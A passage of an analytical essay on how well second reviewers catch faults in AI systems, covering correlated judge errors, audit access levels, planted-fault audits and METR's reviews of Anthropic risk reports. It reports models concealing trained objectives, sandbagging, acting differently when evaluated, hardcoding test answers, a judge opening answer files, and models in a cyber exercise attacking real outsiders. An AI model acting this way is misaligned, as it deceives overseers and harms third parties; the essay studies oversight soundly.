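A common remedy is to take the second model from a different developer. To test how much that matters, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong on a multiple-choice question give the same wrong answer. On a public leaderboard of 71 models, such pairs matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. However, even unrelated models would probably match more often than random choices would, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

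This measure differs from ρ, which concerns how often both models are wrong in the first place. Both measures matter when a verdict explains a failure. Two reviewers who blame a failure on different causes at least show the reader that the cause is uncertain. If the verdict is only pass or fail, two reviewers who miss a fault always agree.

When two models came from the same company, their errors matched 2 points more often on the smaller leaderboard and 7 points more often on the larger. Sharing a base architecture, which Kim and colleagues could check only on the larger leaderboard, added 8 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their errors matched about 13 points more often on the smaller leaderboard and 5 points more often on the larger. A stronger second reviewer makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are therefore more likely to match those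 of a strong first reviewer.

Kim and colleagues then graded the other models using one model's answers as the key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because any wrong answer they shared with it counted as right. The overstatement was larger for models from the same company as that model.

Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a measure that also accounts for the probability a model gives to each answer. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of that work, more capable models made more similar mistakes, and models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues also studied weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports that this supervision was less effective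 when the two models were more similar. These findings are a problem for oversight because developers tend to use their best models as overseers, and those models make the most similar mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues also found that pairing models from different families can lower the correlation between their errors without much reducing the share of false claims that both accept. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true. They took each model's verdicts from its written answers and from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from the model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the share rose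 from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

The formula for joint misses explains why the gain was so small. Each model was wrong often enough that about half of the joint errors would have occurred even if the models had erred independently, and a lower correlation cannot remove those. Two families also had only a single model, and these less accurate models appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, the rise with the second kind of probe disappeared, but mixing families still brought an improvement of at most one point. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a developer would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

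Kohli's panel supports the same conclusion. Its three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Correlations averaged 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for other pairs. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed a much larger difference between same-family and mixed auditors, but their mixed auditor also had a rule-based check, which Kohli's panel lacked.

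Reading a model's activations did not make its errors more independent. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced written answers with probes of the activations, joint acceptance of false claims fell from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent because the probes were more accurate. The correlation between errors was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the probes.

In the same study, Gorbett and colleagues showed a way to prove, without an answer key, that two models share some errors. They paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, such contradictions accounted for 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset, and 5 to 77 per cent of those in probes. The remaining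 shared errors are harder to detect, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as two models that are both right.

### Judges built to a different design

If switching to another developer's model does little to reduce shared mistakes, switching to a different kind of model might do more. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five models marked essays, chatbot replies and other texts against rubrics, on 5,003 judgements that human raters had already scored.

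Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the errors were independent. They repeated the Decider's wrong answer in 86 per cent of verdicts, compared with an expected 48 per cent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95 per cent of Jev's errors and 80 per cent of the Decider's.

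The expected figures are high because the judges share general habits, such as marking lower than people do. Rao and Callison-Burch corrected for these habits by checking how often each judge gave the same wrong mark to other texts with the same criterion and human score. Kohli's baseline also corrects for some of the difficulty of particular items, so the excess in one study is not comparable with the excess in the other.

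Many of these errors are also debatable. Where several people had scored a text, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The models may share a reading of the rubric that some raters would have accepted. The Decider's training data included examples labelled by an OpenAI model closely related to one of the judges, so the Decider and that judge may share a source of error.

Essays by language learners were an exception, since the language models repeated the Decider's wrong marks on them no more often than expected. The models were still not useful as a check, because they were also wrong on all 36 verdicts, and in 20 of these they marked the essay further below the human score than the Decider did.

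Shared errors also limited what the models could achieve together. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. With the cheaper language models, this system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. When Jev was the decision model, most of the confident errors it kept were ones the language model would have made too. The system still often saved money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

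### Overlap by type of fault

Two leading AI reviewers overlapped much less in a test with scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors affected citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters, such as an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper. They gave the papers to 12 AI reviewers and compared which of the 177 astrophysics errors six of the reviewers found.

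The two leading systems were Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Skepthical has separate modules that must open the cited papers, run code to check numbers and use computer algebra to check equations. Claude Code had Skepthical's instructions but could choose which tools to use. Skepthical found 71 per cent of the astrophysics errors and Claude Code 61 per cent. The correlation between the two systems was 0.27 overall, and about 0.04 each for citation errors and numerical errors.

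The published detection rates and correlations imply the following counts.

| Type of error | Planted | Skepthical missed | Claude Code missed | Both missed | Expected if independent within each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 45 | 24 | 33 | 18 | 17.6 |
| Numbers | 45 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics and general | 87 | 19 | 32 | 12 | 6.7 |
| All | 177 | 52 | 69 | 31 | 25.1 |

The correlation between the two reviewers' misses is equally low for citation and numerical errors, but the pair is a good check only on the numerical ones. Only one numerical error got past both reviewers, while 18 of the 45 citation errors did, because each reviewer missed so many of those on its own. The excess shared misses are in mathematics and general matters, where both reviewers missed 12 errors, compared with about 7 expected if they missed errors independently.

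The overall correlation of 0.27 also comes partly from mixing types that differ in difficulty, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. Someone who used only the two overall miss rates would expect 20 shared misses instead of 25.

Claude Code and Skepthical both used Claude Opus 4.7, though Skepthical also used models from OpenAI and Google, so the low correlations cannot come from using unrelated models. The two reviewers differed in procedure. Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did, while Skepthical was required to. The most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.54, was a hosted reviewer from Stanford and a group of language models given only a one-sentence request for a referee report.

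With 45 errors of each type, a true correlation of 0.3 would be hard to rule out. The result also may not extend to other fields. In the machine-learning papers, the models seemed to know the literature well enough to judge many citations from memory, and Claude Code found slightly more citation errors than Skepthical. Zubeldia and colleagues did not measure the overlap in those papers.

A single correlation between two reviewers' mistakes can mislead in both directions. It can hide one type of fault that either reviewer usually catches when the other misses it, and another that both usually miss. Anyone who relies on a second review therefore needs to know how often each reviewer misses each type of fault, and how often both do. For an AI system, that would mean separate figures for, say, undetected cheating by the model, gaps in the developer's monitoring, and unsupported claims in the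 report.

### A person and a model

People and language models make mistakes for different reasons, which makes it attractive to pair a human reviewer with a model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) makes this argument for medicine. Doctors make more errors when they are tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have met recently. Models invent references, and their accuracy changes with the order of the clinical facts. But models learn from text that doctors wrote, so they may pick up the same misleading habits. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues (2025) on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another.

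Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap between clinician and model errors on its own cases before it adopts a model. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 80, only the model on 60, and both on 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about seven cases, so the observed overlap is 2.1 times the expected one. They suggest that a hospital might refuse a model if this ratio is above 1.2.

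That threshold would reject a valuable second opinion. The clinician in the example makes 95 errors and the model gets 80 of those cases right, a conditional catch rate of 84 per cent. The error correlation is only about 0.10. When both the clinician and the model are accurate, the expected number of joint errors is so small that a few hard cases can double it. The conditional catch rate is a better guide to what the model could add, although the hospital would also have to weigh the 60 cases in which the model might lead a correct clinician into an error.

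In many breast cancer screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and an AI system could replace one of them. Amoei and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues (2024) showing that lesions which are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. An AI system that is as accurate as the second radiologist could still find more or fewer of the cancers the first one misses than the second radiologist would, depending on which lesions each tends to miss. Comparing the AI system with a single radiologist would not settle this, so a trial would have to compare the cancers missed by two radiologists with those missed by one radiologist and the AI system.

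A person paired with a model also cannot find the model's misses if they review only what it flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched contractors' conversations after discovering that its filters against biological weapons had not covered them for 11 months. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every human message and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attempts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Staff could correct Sonnet 5's false alarms, but they would not have seen any harmful conversation it failed to flag. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would have tested for such misses.

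### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report

The same Anthropic report, published in August 2026, gives an example of a reviewer from the same model family as the systems under review. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web.

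The review began by acknowledging that a Claude model was assessing a report on Claude models. It described Anthropic's account as candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. First, one part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that, according to the review, was among the most informative about the models' alignment and could have been described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail, but it published the report anyway.

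These criticisms gave new information to readers, who could not see the internal record. They also show that the review would not have endorsed just any draft. But all three came from comparing a draft with files, much like METR's criticism of the staff survey. For that type of fault, the first reviewers were Anthropic's staff. Their likely reasons for leaving something out, such as haste or concern for the company's reputation, may not affect a model in the same way.

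Faults in the models themselves are different. If Claude models tend to judge some harmful behaviour as harmless, a Claude reviewer may overlook it in the record, and so may any Claude model that graded the underlying tests. If the models shared a hidden goal, the reviewer would also have a reason to hide it, and acknowledging this conflict of interest would not reduce it. A favourable verdict from Claude is therefore weak evidence about whether the models have such faults, which is the most important question in an assessment of misalignment.

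A model from another developer would remove part of this problem, because it would be less likely to share a hidden goal with Claude. The gain might be small for ordinary errors of judgement, since changing the developer made little difference for Kohli's judges or for the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested. Giving another company's model the same access to internal files would also be harder.

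People outside the company could have provided a different check. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the report but did not use it, and recommended that the Trust request one at least for the next report. METR later reviewed the misalignment section from outside the company, relying on the report alone, and its review had the opposite strengths to Claude's.

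### From single items to whole systems

These correlations can't be assumed to apply to a review of a whole AI system. Kohli's judges chose between two or three answers, and Kohli cautions that overlap may differ in open-ended work such as reviewing code. Gorbett and colleagues studied fixed claims, and note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written. The error rates also differ. Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the items, whereas a serious fault in a system may be rare.

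Reviewers of a large system also have to decide where to look. The closest evidence on this comes from tests with errors planted in scientific papers, where Skepthical missed citation and numerical errors mainly because it never selected the relevant statement for checking. Two reviewers who choose different statements to check will miss different errors for this reason, even if they would judge any given statement identically. If both follow the outline of the developer's report, they are likely to leave the same areas unexamined.

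How well a developer can estimate the overlap between reviewers depends on the number of systems tested as well as the number of faults. Across the 15 astrophysics papers, the correlation between two AI reviewers' detection rates averaged 0.39, so if one reviewer had trouble finding the faults in a paper, others tended to as well. A developer who measures overlap on many faults in a single model may therefore learn little about the next model, whose faults could be harder for every reviewer to find.

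The item studies give good reason not to assume by default that reviewers' errors are independent. Errors were positively correlated in nearly all comparisons, including those between models from different companies and of different designs. The studies may understate the problem for reviews of whole systems, because every judge had all the material needed to reach the right answer. Reviewers of an AI system often have only what the developer recorded and chose to share. Both reviewers will miss a fault that left no trace in those files, however differently they think.

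## Whether the second reviewer sees new evidence

A reviewer who has only the developer's report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it, but usually can't tell whether the developer left something out, such as an incident.

A second reviewer can still find a good deal by reading carefully. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about the risk from automated research and development (R&D), it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it. METR also criticised the small sample and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A close reader of the report could find the gap in the argument, but a miscount is harder to spot without the individual answers, and METR also had some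 non-public material.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated a key field since its release. New evidence can also support a developer that has argued its case badly.

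Suppose a developer has missed 100 faults. Forty show up in its report, as weak arguments or figures that don't match, and the other 60 can't be detected from it. A careful reader who finds 80 per cent of the visible faults finds 32, and adding more readers can't raise the total above 40. A less thorough reviewer who can also use the model and the company's files, and who finds half of all the faults, finds 50. But this reviewer also has more material to search, and if that reduces the share of faults they find to below 32 per cent, the developer would have done better to hire the careful reader.

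### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With *black-box* access, a reviewer chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. With *white-box* access, the reviewer can also see the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and the activations it computes for each input, and can train the model further. *Grey-box* access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities of possible next words. *Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. The table below adds the report itself, and separates training data from internal documents and staff.

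| What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer can do with it | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's report | Check the reasoning and compare it with other published documents | Conclusions that don't follow, inconsistent figures, risks missing from the argument |
| The model's outputs | Run new tests and try to provoke bad behaviour | Harmful behaviour and abilities that the right prompts bring out |
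| The model's internals | Study activations, search systematically for failures, train the model further | Dormant abilities, concealed knowledge, rare failures |
| Training data and code | Examine what the model learned from and how | Harmful or biased data, test questions that leaked into training |
| Internal documents and staff | Compare the report with the company's records and ask about gaps | Omitted incidents, selective reporting, safeguards that fail in practice |

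One kind of access does not make up for the lack of another. A reviewer with a model's weights may never learn that the developer's monitoring has been failing, and a reviewer with every internal memo but no access to the model has to trust the company's measurements.

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside reviews of leading companies' models had mostly been black-box. They argued that this leaves too much to guesswork, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. Reviewers pick the inputs that seem relevant and can miss failures that only unusual ones trigger. Black-box reviewers also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The developer's own test results are especially useful to a second reviewer, who can see what the developer has already tried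 and try something else.

Developers have reason to worry that a reviewer with white-box access might leak the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that reduces this risk by letting reviewers run any analysis on the weights but not copy them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access and treats it as the minimum for an audit, because such access provides concrete evidence about the system under review. This is an advantage over documents, which may describe the system wrongly. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong for current models, because leading models can behave differently when someone is evaluating them, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

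A reviewer can also receive a lot of evidence, little of it independent. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. Its main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, all provided by Anthropic. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access to the model. If Anthropic had run its benchmarks in a way that understated the model's abilities, most of the 212 scores could have led both Anthropic and METR to underestimate the model. METR's own tests were the part of the assessment most likely to reveal such a mistake.

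### Searches for planted faults

Researchers can test how much access helps reviewers by planting a fault in a model and counting how many reviewers find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training was scored, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams with different levels of access then searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. With only four teams, it is hard to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. People can't repeat the search once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues (2025) later gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

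*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained not to confess to it. In each run, an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator did 16 runs per model with each set of tools.

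With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent and needed only black-box access. It used a helper model to write many varied passages of text for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on those with the strongest training against confession.

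These results count against assuming that deeper access makes a review better. They are weaker evidence against the value of the access itself, because the investigator often had the relevant information and failed to use it. One model had been trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the answers to the test cases into its code. A tool that read the model's activations pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect AI agents to make better use of the evidence they have as they improve. They also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

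Some evidence even made the investigator worse. In one condition, it could read summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, had held with the model. The summaries helped with some behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs, the investigator noticed that the model deferred to users who were wrong, compared with 17 runs without the summaries. But it found an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to follow up what Petri had flagged. Overall success fell to 30.9 per cent. A second reviewer who starts with the first reviewer's transcripts could likewise focus on what the first reviewer had already looked for.

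Taylor and colleagues tested whether training a model helps auditors detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged while others were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It classified most of the models wrongly and accused honest ones. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This helped it find a sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified most of the models wrongly.

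Here the same people judged the same models before and after their access grew, so the comparison is fairer than one between different teams. The extra hours may still account for some of the gain, and one team's work on five models is too little to give a reliable catch rate. With the added access, a single correct example was enough to bring out the full ability of the sandbagging models, but training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

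### Two METR reviews of one Anthropic report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with very different access. Jurkovic and colleagues published the first review on October 20. It covered the risk that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, would cause harm in high-stakes settings. The reviewers had only the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, mainly because its models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

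Even with this limited access, the reviewers saw examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the published one. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on November 5 and drew on extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for this risk.

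According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private report was less reassuring than its public one. The public report described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. The private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

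That calculation needed only the unredacted report, so METR could have made it without interviewing anyone. METR's wider access, which Brinsa dates from August 12 to October 29, added evidence including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and conversations with researchers. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could place unreleased and released models on the same timeline. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump.

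This access did not settle the matter. A rate 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised METR, and its estimates from benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on what it assumed about task difficulty. Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. A reviewer with full access to a company's records can at best learn what the company knows. To learn more, the reviewer has to produce evidence, and METR did not ask for or receive the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

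The two reviews cover different sections of the report and different risks, so their findings may differ because of the subject rather than the level of access. More access also did not produce a harsher verdict. Both reviews accepted that the risk was low, and the reviewers who had only the report strongly criticized how little it established. In a fairer test, one team would record its verdict on a section after reading only the report, and again after seeing the company's files.

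### Evidence found before the review began

Giving a reviewer wider access can also lead the developer to find new evidence. Anthropic's staff found a fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for its original search because it had many transcripts to cover and wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, was in that set.

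This did not require METR to read the transcripts. People who hand records to an outsider have to check whether the collection is complete, which may be why the developer noticed what a search for suspicious cases had missed. If METR had asked only for a finished report, nobody would have had to gather the transcripts. This benefit of a second reviewer is easy to overlook because the discovery appears under the developer's name.

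The discovery prompted a much wider search. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents again is only a modest test, because a search that catches each such incident half the time would still catch all four once in 16 attempts. Claude was also judging the conduct of other Claude models, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

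### Evidence that only the reviewer can see

Wider access gives the reviewer more information, but the public may not see it. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the assessment that accompanied the November review, though METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers can therefore see roughly where evidence is missing, but must trust METR's judgement about its contents.

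Cotra argued in September 2026, before this assessment appeared, that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then learn which safety practices work and try them on their own systems. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set safety standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepted that limits on staff time and the need to protect intellectual property rule out complete openness. Cotra worked on a METR investigation that was published with an appendix on its methods but without the prompts and code. Even so, Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret its findings about as well as the investigators could.

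The case for redaction is also partly about safety. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access, which for METR now resembles an employee's, and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public. In the November case, Anthropic said the redacted details could speed up other AI developers. If the worry is that AI research is moving too fast to oversee, publishing details that speed it up would add to the danger. A company would probably also show its reviewers less if it expected everything to be published.

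The same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reviewer who has seen the deleted text can tell which reason accounts for a given deletion, while other outsiders cannot. For its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic showed all the redacted passages to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This guards against deletions that only save embarrassment, provided the reviewers are free to object in public. It helps less when deletions are justified but leave readers unable to check the conclusion.

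How much readers lose from redaction depends on how clear the evidence is. If the redacted evidence is a plain fact, such as the number of times a safeguard failed, a reader who trusts the reviewer's honesty loses little. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence in November had several plausible interpretations, and its staff were not unanimous. A reader who could see that evidence might have sided with the minority. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

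The subject of the review also matters. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR was studying whether agents inside the companies might escape human control, and evidence on this may be less useful to a competitor than evidence on how to speed up research.

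Hidden evidence also affects every later review, because if METR is the only outsider who has seen the files, anyone who relies on its published account will miss whatever METR missed, just as a reader of a developer's report misses what the developer left out. A British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Another evaluator or a government institute could test METR's interpretation by reading the evidence confidentially, without publishing the details. The public would still have to trust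 both reviewers' accounts of what they saw, but a disagreement between them would at least show that the evidence supports more than one conclusion.

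## Whether the second reviewer uses different tests

A reviewer with good access to a model and the developer's files can recheck the developer's analysis, rerun its test, run a different test of the same claim, or test a claim that nobody has tested. These options expose different errors.

| What the second reviewer does | Error it can expose | What it leaves unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecks the analysis of the same results | A mistake in calculation or reasoning | Chance, the method, the choice of question |
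| Reruns the same test | A result that came about by chance | The method, the choice of question |
| Runs a different test of the same claim | A flawed method | The choice of question |
| Tests a claim nobody tested | A wrong or missing question | The original claim |

While rechecking an analysis, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative. Recounting the answers could not show whether 16 other employees would have answered differently. METR would have had to repeat the survey to find that out.

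Chance affects test results most when bad behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in 0.3 per cent of runs, a test of 100 runs has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. Another 100 runs lower that to 55 per cent, and it takes about 1,000 runs in total to reach 5 per cent. A second reviewer who only reruns the test can therefore add a good deal of information, if the test can detect the behaviour at all.

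Some errors persist however often the same review is repeated. Zietsman (2026) had Claude look for planted bugs in short programs and review each program five times. Claude caught a mistake in how one program calculated a start-up's share options in four of the five reviews, so a repeat would probably have corrected the one miss. It never caught a wrong method for estimating interest rates between two known dates. All five reviews raised a different concern and declared the program correct. In a later experiment, Google's Gemini opened the files containing the answers before it gave its verdicts. Rerunning Gemini in the same way would only have reproduced the flaw, so Zietsman changed the set-up so that Gemini could not open the files.

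A test can also work as intended but fail to measure a behaviour that matters. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of the models took action against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Rechecking the scores or rerunning the test would not have revealed this, because the scores measured only the models' ability to carry out attacks, not whether they would stay within the exercise. AISI then built a test for that behaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model, which AISI tested before its public release, attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

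### Two lines of support for one safety claim

Engineers combined different kinds of evidence for safety claims long before anyone tested language models. A British defence standard, for example, suggested supporting a claim about software with both a logical proof and statistical testing. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much a second line of argument, or leg, adds to the first.

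The example is a safety system that should fail fewer than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. In the testing leg, engineers run the system many times and see no failures. This leg depends on the *oracle*, which is whatever decides if each output is right. In the proof leg, engineers show that the software matches its specification, the written statement of what it should do. Confidence is the probability an expert gives to the safety claim, and doubt is one minus that probability.

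In one reasonably plausible case, adding the proof cut the doubt to a third of what testing alone had left. Littlewood and Wright warn against expecting much more. Two legs that each give 90 per cent confidence would together give 99 per cent only if they were independent, and their underlying assumptions are often related. For example, someone who misunderstands what the system is for may write the same mistake into both the specification and the test oracle. Littlewood and Wright make the worst-case assumption that software always passes a proof against a wrong specification and that testing with a wrong oracle never shows a failure.

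Their most surprising result is that a successful second leg can lower confidence. An invented example, based on a simplified version of their model, shows how. In it, 100 of 1,000 systems have a wrong specification and 100 have a wrong oracle. A fifth of the systems with a correct specification are unsafe, and two-fifths of those with a wrong specification are unsafe. Testing with a correct oracle stops every unsafe system and passes every safe one. A proof against a correct specification succeeds only if the software is flawless, but software can be safe without being flawless.

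| | Chance that a system is unsafe after passing tests | After passing tests and proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10 systems have both wrong; 70% with a correct specification are flawless | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 50 systems have both wrong; 70% with a correct specification are flawless | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| 50 systems have both wrong; 5% with a correct specification are flawless | 3.7% | 16% |

The proof removes most of the doubt in the top row, where errors in the specification and the oracle are independent. It removes only about a quarter of the doubt in the middle row, where the two are often wrong together.

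In the bottom row, 810 systems pass the tests, and 30 of them are unsafe. Only 125 also pass the proof. Of these, 45 are flawless and have a correct specification. The other 80 have a wrong specification, and 20 of them are unsafe. Flawless software is so rare here that most systems that pass the proof have a wrong specification. A wrong specification also makes a wrong oracle more likely, which weakens the earlier evidence from testing.

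Littlewood and Wright take no position on how often this happens when experts judge real systems. It happens only when the second result is hard to explain unless the test is faulty, so an ordinary pass should not cause alarm. But if a model passes every behavioural test after its immediate predecessor failed most of them, a reader has some reason to ask whether the tests still work.

Sometimes the two legs differ only in who carries them out. Littlewood and Wright think this can be reasonable where hard evidence is scarce and much depends on expert judgement, since separate teams may avoid making identical mistakes. Using separate teams does not protect against a mistaken assumption that both were given.

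### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal alignment tests on the other's publicly available models. They published the results together in August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

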